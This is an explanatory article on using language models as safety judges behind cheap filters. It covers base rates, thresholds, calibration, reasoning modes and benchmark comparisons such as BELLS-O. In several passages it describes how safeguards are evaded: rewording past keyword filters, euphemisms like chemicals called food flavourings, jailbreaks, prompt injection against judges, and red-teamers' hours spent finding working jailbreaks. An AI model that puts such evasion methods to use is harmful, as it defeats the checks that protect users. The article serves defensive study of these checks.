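# Language models as judges in high-stakes filtering: what they add to fast filters and how the judged text can mislead them

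## What judge models and fast filters are, and how their errors are counted

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that takes a written policy (the rules for which content or actions a service blocks) and a piece of content, and returns a verdict or a score. Companies that run AI services use judges to refuse dangerous requests, to moderate what people and models write, and to approve or stop the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Judges are slower and more expensive than other checks, so they are seldom used alone. Usually a fast filter, meaning any cheap first check such as a list of forbidden words, screens the traffic before the judge does.

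A slower judge model can catch harmful requests that a fast filter misses. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 systems that screen the inputs and outputs of language models, includes a message in which someone announces a plan to overdose on cough syrup. The paper's paraphrasing step turned it into a question about how much cold medicine to take "not to wake up from my slumber". A rule that blocks the word "overdose" stops the original but passes the rewording, in which each word is harmless by itself, while a careful reader would stop both. Real conversations can be harder still. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warns that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in ordinary talk.

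### The kinds of checker, from cheap to expensive

Keyword rules match text against a list of words or patterns, which takes very little compute. They miss harmful text that uses a synonym not on the list, and they block harmless text, such as a nurse's question about how to treat an overdose.

A probe takes nearly as little computation for whoever runs the model it protects. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out an answer. The probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies the activations at every token by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the whole text and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own calculation. *Building Production-Ready Probes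 For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and puts the computation they need at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model needs for the same check.

Small text classifiers are separate models that read the text itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual training method, in which people label thousands of examples under a policy and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels. The classifier is not given the policy and infers the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

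Guard models are small or mid-sized language models trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard was an early example. Judges cost the most. A judge can be a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt, or a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained to reason from any policy a developer supplies. The line between guards and judges is blurred, but a judge receives the rules along with the content, and an operator can rewrite those rules in an afternoon.

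When Waibl and colleagues screened model outputs, the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 0.13 seconds per item and cost about 9 cents per thousand items, while GPT-5.2 as a judge took 1.12 seconds and cost 95 cents. A judge can also be cheaper than a guard model. For incoming requests processed one at a time, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b cost 6 cents per thousand as a judge, compared with 13 cents for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Batching reduced the guard model's cost to 0.4 cents. Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the protected one to check every interaction could double the cost of the service.

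### From grading chatbots to gating decisions

Judge models were first used to grade the answers of other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for humans to grade. GPT-4 either picked the better of two answers or scored a single one. It agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. A wrong grade made the chatbot rankings only slightly less accurate.

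The same technique then spread to other tasks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 papers, lists judges that filter data, monitor agents and detect attacks. OpenAI's internal judge, Safety Reasoner, blocks unsafe output from the video generator Sora 2 in real time. It is also one of the safeguards around GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, where small classifiers pick out text about biology or self-harm for it to review. OpenAI reports that in some launches this kind of reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power.

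The 80% figure is weak evidence of how well a judge does this newer job, because it measures agreement on which of two answers reads better, not the ability to find one dangerous request among thousands of ordinary ones. A gating judge also usually scores each item separately, and Zheng and colleagues expected such absolute scores to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

### Counting the errors

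A checker can pass something harmful, which is a miss, or flag something harmless, which is a false alarm. Its detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Some papers call the detection rate "recall". *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models that watch other models for misbehaviour, uses the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate.

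Neither rate depends on how common harm is. The person who has to deal with the flags cares about a third number, precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and runs a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate.

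| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 flags in 100 are false alarms, even though the filter sounds excellent. Better detection would hardly help, because a filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise precision to almost 9%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could raise no more than one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless requests.

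This problem has long been known in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation with a million log records and two break-ins a day, each break-in affecting ten records. Even a detector that never misses needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that people would ignore the alarms by then. He drew on studies of power station and factory operators, who seem to lose trust in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

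How often harm occurs on AI services varies by type of harm, and few figures are public. OpenAI calls the mental-health conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". According to the news site The Decoder, the company roughly estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show indicators of suicide or self-harm and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. Among 800 million users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The share of messages is probably lower than the share of users, since most of what these users write in a week will be about something else.

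Benchmarks tend to use much higher base rates, which inflates the precision they report. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that go off course, pattern rules caught 86% of the bad cases but also flagged 78% of the good ones, while a judge caught 95.4% and flagged 5.6%. At the test set's base rate of 8.1%, that gives the rules a precision of 9% and the judge 60%. If the judge kept the same error rates on traffic where one case in 10,000 is harmful, its precision would fall below 0.2%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee an AI system's unethical actions, uses a base rate of 8%, which is a rate of malicious user queries chosen as the closest available proxy.

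Small test sets also hide the problem. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had a false-positive rate of 0.0% on the incoming requests in Waibl and colleagues' test set, but only 300 of those requests were harmless. Zero errors in 300 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1%, the rate that produced 9,999 false alarms in the table.

Most checkers return a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters built at Anthropic to block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The researchers set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An earlier version of their system had refused 0.38% of live traffic, or 3,800 requests per million,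 a rate they considered a limit on its use. The newer version flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million, in a trial on live traffic.

A threshold tuned on one stream of traffic may produce a different false-alarm rate on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from a different chat service. At those rates, a million harmless prompts would produce 20,000 to 36,000 false alarms instead of the expected 10,000.

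### When blocking is worth it

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a high-stakes decision, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, and the harm cannot be undone. A forum can delete an insult an hour late, but nobody can recall instructions for a pathogen once a user has copied them, or restore files after an agent has deleted the only copy. The check therefore has to finish before the answer or the action goes out.

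Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule for such choices: take the option with the lowest expected cost. Let a miss cost L and a false alarm cost c, count correct decisions as free, and let p be the probability that a given request is harmful. Passing the request has an expected cost of p·L. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c. Blocking is cheaper when

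p·L > (1 − p)·c, that is, when p > c/(c + L).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold in this form. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, it drops to 0.1%, and the operator should block even requests that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that is right to refuse a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

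A request flagged by the filter in the table has about a 0.9% probability of being harmful. Under the rule, blocking every flagged request is therefore worthwhile once a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. At L = 1,000c, the total is 9,999c for the false alarms plus 5,000c for the five misses, compared with 100,000c without a filter. The filter is well worth using, but two-thirds of the remaining total comes from turning away harmless people. If L rises further, the operator lowers the threshold to catch the five missed requests, which multiplies the false alarms. At L = 9,999c, the blocking threshold equals the base rate of 0.01%, so without a filter, refusing everyone would be as good as letting everyone in.

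A person or model that carefully reviews the 10,094 flagged requests could release most of the 9,999 harmless ones, saving up to c on each, but would lose L for each of the 95 harmful ones released. Human reviewers can do this for some services, but they can't do it within a second or two, or for millions of users. Judge models can, and they mostly run behind a fast filter in an arrangement engineers call a cascade.

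The p in the rule has to be a real probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. Developers commonly train on data in which half the examples are harmful. Elkan proved a formula for correcting a score to a different base rate. By that formula, a score of 0.99 from such a classifier means a probability of about 1% when one request in 10,000 is harmful. Developers often skip the formula and try out thresholds on held-out data. Kramár and colleagues do this for a safeguard against cyberattacks by minimising a weighted sum of the error rates, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. This weighting makes sense when harmful requests are rare. If harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, a one-percentage-point rise in the false alarm rate does more total harm than the same rise in the miss rate unless L exceeds 9,999c.

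In high-stakes decisions, someone may also be trying to cause a miss. A detection rate of 95% describes a fixed set of test cases, and an attacker can search for requests like the other 5%. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection is text placed in content so that a model reading it takes it as an instruction. A judge has to read the content, so it is exposed to this as well. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to a particular defence, usually over repeated attempts. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, publishes a fuller taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine-learning systems.

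Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A percentage is a poor measure of defense against such attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues also measure the attacker's effort. Testers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question against an older Anthropic system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimate. They found one such jailbreak, after 100 hours, against a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it.

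## How a judge model turns a policy and a text into a verdict

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contains a sample policy on dangerous online dares, for services with teenage users. The policy allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?", since Benadryl is an ordinary allergy medicine. It forbids "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?", because the challenge is to take too much of it.

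To get a verdict on the second question, the operator's software combines the policy and the question into one prompt. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy goes into the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the operator, and the question goes into the user message. The guide recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few short borderline examples. If the verdict is on a chatbot's answer, the operator usually adds the request that led to it to the same prompt. If it is on an agent, the operator usually adds the record of the agent's actions so far.

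The model computes the activations for each token of the prompt from that token and those before it. The activations for "challenge" therefore depend on the policy as well as the question, so one model can reach different verdicts under different policies. Nothing in the computation keeps the policy separate from the content. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to give the system message priority, but in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) the model tended to handle conflicting instructions worse than the gpt-oss models it came from.

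At the end of the prompt the model starts to write. The operator can ask for the verdict immediately or for reasoning first.

### A verdict in one token

Before it writes a token, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are called logits, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a judge with 3 billion parameters that answers a yes/no question about a text, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The software reads the logits of "yes" and "no", ignores the rest, and computes

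s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_yes − z_no)).

The second form is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. Equal logits give a score of 0.5. A "yes" logit that is 2 lower than the "no" logit gives 0.12, and one that is 3 higher gives 0.95. Shieldstral flags a text at 0.5, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 would also catch the text that scored 0.12.

This kind of verdict is quick because the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then writes a single token. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter judge from NVIDIA that can answer with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, it took about 33 milliseconds to check a text against a custom policy when handling one request at a time. However, a single-token verdict gives the operator no explanation. The formula also returns a score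 when the model was about to write something other than "yes" or "no", and that score may mean very little.

Even a normal score is usually a poor estimate of probability. A judge is well calibrated if, among the texts it labels with 90% confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, checked this for nine guard models on 12 datasets. They sorted each model's predictions into bins by confidence and measured the expected calibration error,

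ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. A bin with an average confidence of 95% in which 80% of the labels are correct has a gap of 15 percentage points. The lowest average error was 14.4% for requests, from a model called WildGuard, and 11.4% for answers, from MD-Judge. Several models gave most of their labels with more than 90% confidence. Stronger classifiers haven't solved this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ranks Qwen3Guard among the best guards at telling safe from unsafe, but also reports that it makes many errors with over 90% confidence.

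An operator who uses such scores in the blocking rule will block too much or too little. Liu and colleagues tried two corrections. Temperature scaling divides both logits by a constant, fitted on labelled examples, which pulls overconfident scores back towards the middle. Contextual calibration estimates the model's bias towards one label regardless of the text and corrects for it without labelled examples. Temperature scaling worked better for answers and contextual calibration for requests. Neither changes how a judge ranks texts, so the detection rate at a given false-positive rate stays the same.

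### A verdict after written reasoning

A reasoning judge writes out its argument before giving a label. On the second Benadryl question, it might write that buying the medicine is allowed, that "to try the challenge" shows an intention to misuse it, and that the rule against facilitating dares therefore applies. gpt-oss-safeguard puts this text in a separate channel, and the operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The final output can be a 0 or 1, a label with the number of the violated rule, or a label followed by a short rationale.

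The model writes from left to right, so its reasoning can influence the label only if it comes before the label. That reasoning also makes the method slow, because each token needs its own pass through the model, and an argument of several hundred tokens needs several hundred passes, one after another.

In return, a person can check which rule the judge applied and whether the argument holds. *LPG* (2026) makes this easier by having its judge follow a fixed order. The judge writes down what the user actually wants before it considers any rule, and if its verdict is "unsafe", it must cite each violated rule by number. The paper reports that separating intent from rules works more reliably than mixing them.

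Whether reasoning improves the verdict depends on how one measures it. On custom policies, Singh and colleagues' judge had an average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.85 both with and without reasoning. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found a larger effect when they ran the same models in both modes. To score a reasoned verdict, they let the model finish reasoning and then read the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe". Reasoning generally raised accuracy at the default threshold, but it made results worse when they tightened the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless texts. At that threshold, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters detected 40.0% of the harmful texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. On a service with 100 harmful requests in a million, reasoning would reduce the number caught from 40 to 14, with about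 ten thousand false alarms in either mode.

Without reasoning, many of the judge's scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wrong verdicts tended to be among them. With reasoning, nearly all scores were close to 0 or 1, including those for wrong verdicts. In one example, the "unsafe" score for a harmless text rose from 9% at the start of the judge's reasoning to 99% by the end. By that point, the logits mostly reflect the conclusion the reasoning has already reached. A threshold can't separate correct verdicts from errors that have the same score.

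Asking the judge how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. At the 1% limit, Chegini and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B detected 15.5% of harmful texts using the confidence it stated after reasoning, 16.8% using its logits after reasoning, and 30.6% using its logits without reasoning. Stated confidence tends to come in a few coarse steps, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. The sample output in OpenAI's guide gives confidence as "high", and a field like that would be coarser still.

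Averaging the logit-based scores from runs with and without reasoning worked better. Chegini and colleagues tested this on a related task, checking whether an answer is supported by its source documents. On questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised detection from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging raised it to 79.2%. Averaging requires the operator to run the judge twice. The models in these experiments were open ones from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may lose less.

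A judge can also reason only when it seems necessary. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, argues that long reasoning adds delay and often little accuracy on routine cases. Its judge has a fast mode, a slow mode that goes through the policy rule by rule, and a hybrid mode that gives a quick label and continues only if its confidence in that label is low. The quick label can bias the reasoning that follows, so the developers left that first token out of part of the training to weaken the effect.

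### General, policy-trained and fine-tuned judges

An operator can choose between a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt, a model trained to apply any policy, and a classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples for one policy.

To follow arbitrary policies, a model must learn to use the rules it is given. OpenAI trained its internal Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning that rewarded labels matching human experts' judgements. Calvi and colleagues paired each harmful text with a question it should trigger and a closely related one it shouldn't, so that the model couldn't succeed by spotting harm in general. Their base model flagged nothing before safety training. Training on public datasets brought its F1 on unfamiliar categories to 61.1%, and adding the generated pairs raised it to 84.4%.

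OpenAI's technical report compares general models with policy-trained ones. In its internal test, each model had to label a text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label matched. The report also gives F1 scores on two public datasets: OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to an open-source chatbot.

| Model | All labels correct | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
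|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A judge that scores 46.3% overall can be much more accurate on each individual policy. If it has the same accuracy a on each of k policies and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability a^k. Under these assumptions, 46.3% overall would mean about 86% accuracy per label with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or separate misses from false alarms, so the test can't show how well any of these models would perform at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

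Policy training added 11.5 points to the smaller gpt-oss model's score and 13.8 to the larger one's. The larger trained model, six times the size of the smaller one, scored less than 3 points higher. The smaller trained model scored about the same as gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model that OpenAI describes as much larger. On the public datasets, training added only 2.5 to 4.2 points. OpenAI's models may have an advantage on a test that uses OpenAI's own policies and labels.

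The table does not include a classifier fine-tuned for a single policy. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It also lists the judge's time and computing demands as a limitation. It recommends the judge for new or changing harms, for subjects too subtle for small classifiers, and for operators without enough examples to train a classifier.

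Fine-tuning a model on one policy can also make it worse at applying others. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. On randomly chosen posts, a version of Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap.

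Developers have released several policy-following judges since gpt-oss-safeguard, with *AdaGuard* (2026), published in October, among the latest. Shieldstral matched gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on standard text benchmarks, with an F1 of 84.9% each, though it is about a seventh of the size and writes only one token. On policies chosen to differ from its training categories, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1%. This second test probably favored Shieldstral, because Calvi and colleagues built it with the same method of contrasting pairs that they had used for training. Each question also concerned a single category, whereas real policies have exceptions and rules that interact. When the SingGuard developers changed the rules at run time, their judge's slow mode was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for a general model.

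### Errors that need no attacker

A judge model can only be as exact as its policy. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's categories, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Detailed rules on what each category covers and exempts roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Only 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts were harmful, so the size of the gain is uncertain. For the best model, examples of past decisions worked about as well as written rules but cost about three times as much.

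A more detailed policy also gives the judge more rules to confuse. OpenAI's guide says policies work best at roughly 400 to 600 tokens, and reports small but meaningful losses in accuracy when an operator adds more policies to the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues count 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. The guide suggests condensing each category of a long policy, stating which rule applies when two conflict, avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

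The wording of a policy can affect the verdict even when its meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges records of AI agents' actions together with a safety policy, then rewrote the policy in ways that three human annotators agreed were equivalent. For four small commercial models, the rewrites changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts, beyond the number that changed when the researchers reran the original prompt. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. In one case, the judge called an agent's correct refusal of an illegal request unsafe every time under the original policy. Moving the exceptions apparently corrected this mistake, although they had nothing to do with the case.

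Weng and colleagues found that replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of judges' verdicts, almost all in the right direction. This contradicts their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to real changes in the rules. Still, rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed 2.7% to 6.5% of verdicts on clear-cut cases alone, which is a problem for a gating system that can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, showed no excess changes, so the weakness may be fading in the best judges.

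Some judges did not always return a usable verdict. Gemini 3 Flash gave malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons with a reworded policy, even after retries. An operator has to decide in advance whether to block or allow a request when the judge returns no usable verdict.

The same prompt can also produce different verdicts. Language models normally pick tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from rounding differences in the provider's hardware, which depend on how the server batches requests. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and when a judge writes out its reasoning,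 one different word can change the rest of the argument.

Weng and colleagues measured changes of 0.7% to 6.8% between reruns at temperature 0, with GPT-5.6 Sol near the top at 6.3%. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports a range of 2% to 9% for leading models. Most of the instability is in close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times and gave the same verdict every time for 40 of them. A majority vote over several runs would make the other verdicts more stable, but would take several times as much compute. Without a vote, two users who send the same borderline message may be treated differently.

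Written reasoning should make such errors easier to find, but the reasoning can also be wrong. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning directly, because it wants developers to see how the model reaches its labels. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. The technical report gives no rate for this, so an operator would have to measure it.

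Citations help to some extent. Majumdar and colleagues asked two open models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy behind their verdicts. Each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited. When the two disagreed on a verdict, they also tended to cite different rules, so the policy's writers can use these disagreements to find where the text allows two readings. A program can check that a cited rule exists, but a person or another model has to check that it fits the case. Even a rule that fits may not be what produced the verdict.

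## What judge models catch that fast filters miss, and where they do not

Despite these errors, a judge model has advantages over a fast filter, most obviously that it can weigh what the writer wants. One request in Waibl and colleagues' test set asks how to get into someone's browsing data secretly. Help desks often get harmless questions about browsing data, and this one is harmful only because the other person isn't supposed to know. The same ability should prevent false alarms. If someone pastes a gardening question into a role-play script written for jailbreaks, the message looks like an attack, but the answer can't hurt anyone.

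A judge can also read an answer alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Read alone, such an answer looks something like a recipe, but a checker that also sees the question can work out that the flavourings stand for chemicals.

General-purpose models are trained on text in many languages and formats, which helps them recognise a request that someone has translated, encoded or broken up. When Waibl and colleagues translated harmful requests into less common languages, GPT-5.2 flagged 88.8% of them, while Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small attack detector from Meta, flagged 0.9%.

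A judge can apply a rule for which nobody has collected examples. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system that applies written policies without training on them. In one example, a text recommended cinnamon and raw egg for regulating blood sugar, and the system labelled it unsafe under a rule against presenting false information as fact. The system also cited a ban on attempts to bypass safeguards, which seems irrelevant to this text. A filter trained on threats and weapons would be unlikely to flag it. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared its hand-written rules with a strong general-purpose judge on AI agent actions unlike those the rules were built for. The rules were right 48% of the time, and the judge was right about 84 to 85% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

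None of this strictly requires a large model. A small classifier can also take the question as input, and a guard model can learn a lot about intent from labelled examples. How much a judge adds depends on the filter it is compared with and the kind of traffic.

### How BELLS-O compares judges with filters

*BELLS-O*, the broadest comparison so far, covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are guard models or small attack detectors. The others are general-purpose models that Waibl and colleagues used as judges, with a one-line instruction to answer 1 if the text was harmful and 0 if it was not. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. They measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, time per item and cost per thousand items.

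They used eight sets of test cases:

| Test set | Harmful | Harmless | Where the cases came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,100 | 300 | Handwritten, taken from older datasets, or generated |
| Answers | 1,000 | 300 | Generated by an uncensored model |
| In-house jailbreaks | 5,507 | 899 | 720 requests in 13 kinds of disguise |
| BET | 8,233 | 836 | 11 requests in combinations of 148 building blocks |
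| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 210 | Public dataset |
| In-the-Wild | 1,364 | none | Public collection of real users' jailbreaks |
| deepset | 263 | 399 | Public prompt-injection dataset |
| Malignant | 199 | 1,367 | Public prompt-injection dataset |

The requests cover 11 kinds of harm, from weapons of mass destruction to plagiarism. Two of the researchers approved every request and left out anything borderline. They checked the answers less thoroughly, with one person reviewing 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones.

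Generating test cases with a language model nearly made the results misleading. In the first run, a small Mistral model used as a judge scored well above the other systems, with about 97% detection. A modified Mistral model had written the generated requests, and their style apparently helped the judge detect them. After the researchers had a different model paraphrase those requests, the judge's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

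### Plainly harmful requests and answers

Guard models did as well as judges at detecting undisguised harm. The table shows only the system with the highest detection rate and those not significantly behind it.

| System | Type | Detection | False positives | Seconds per item | Cents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests** | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Guard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | 12.9 |
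| gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 6.4 |
| Ministral 3B | Judge | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| **Answers** | | | | | |
| Ministral 3B | Judge | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | 95.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | 10.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | 24.3 |

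The specialised systems and the judges had similar median detection rates on requests, at 89.0% and 89.5%. Both groups included some poor performers. Google's ShieldGemma-2B, a guard model, caught only 18.3%.

The specialised systems were about five times faster at the median. Part of that gap is network delay, because most of them ran on a local machine while the judges ran on their providers' servers. Among systems that ran remotely, the specialised ones were still about three times faster.

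Cost depends more on how the operator runs a model than on its type. The guard models' costs in the table are for a rented graphics processor that handles one item at a time, whereas the judges' prices already reflect that providers batch many customers' requests together. When Waibl and colleagues processed 512 items at once, the guard models' costs fell by a median factor of 26. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, then cost less than a tenth of a cent per thousand requests and still caught 92.7% of the harmful ones. A service needs heavy traffic to fill such batches, and each request must wait for its whole batch to finish.

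Systems with equal detection rates can miss different things. Of the 1,100 harmful requests, the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 56, and the judge, gpt-oss-120b, caught 23 of those. The guard caught 40 that the judge missed. A service that blocked whatever either of them flagged would miss 33, a detection rate of 97%, with a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. Among harmful answers, GPT-5.2 caught 20 of the 42 that the guard missed. A judge can add these catches only if it sees items that the guard has passed, and many cascades don't send it those items.

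The guard's false-positive rate of zero may not hold with real users. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the researchers counted as harmful. Counting it as harmless would have lowered detection on requests from 94.9% to 82.3%. The stricter setting caused no false positives here because every harmless request was plainly harmless, but on a real service many acceptable messages would probably be labelled "controversial".

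Judges may do even worse on harder material. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared general-purpose models with four guard models on the same items. On average, the general models flagged 32.9% of harmless items and missed 18.2% of harmful ones. The guard model WildGuard did better on both measures, at 13.1% and 10.9%. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma flagged only 3.8% of harmless items but missed half the harmful ones. These results are weaker evidence against judges than they seem, because an average can hide good models and some of the guards had trained on some of the benchmarks. In BELLS-O, by contrast, all but one of the judges flagged under 1% of harmless requests, so the results depend heavily on the choice of test items.

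A high overall score can also hide poor performance on one subject. GPT-5.2 caught 99.8% of requests for help with hacking but only 66.6% of requests about self-harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38.2% of the self-harm requests, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 91.0%. The two low scores are surprising because so much depends on intent in this subject. The instruction asked whether a prompt was "harmful", and some models may not apply that word to a message from someone in distress. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better on harmful answers about self-harm, catching 95.2% and 89.0% of them.

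Other instructions would have produced a different ranking. With a longer, policy-style instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on requests rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. Adding the list of harm categories brought GPT-5.2 back up only to 89.8%. Waibl and colleagues used the short instruction for every judge, so the scores they report understate what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can do.

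Some judges did not always give a verdict. gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on 19.7% of the requests, mostly because it declined to answer, as it would if a user had sent it the harmful request directly. Waibl and colleagues left these cases out of its scores and consider such a judge unusable. But refusals are still informative, because in the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests the model refused about 27% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. An operator could reasonably count a refusal as a flag.

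A judge's performance can change even if the operator changes nothing. The share of harmful requests that GPT-5.2 caught was 4.3 percentage points lower than in a run about six months earlier. The researchers had specified the exact model version both times and couldn't find the cause.

### Disguised requests

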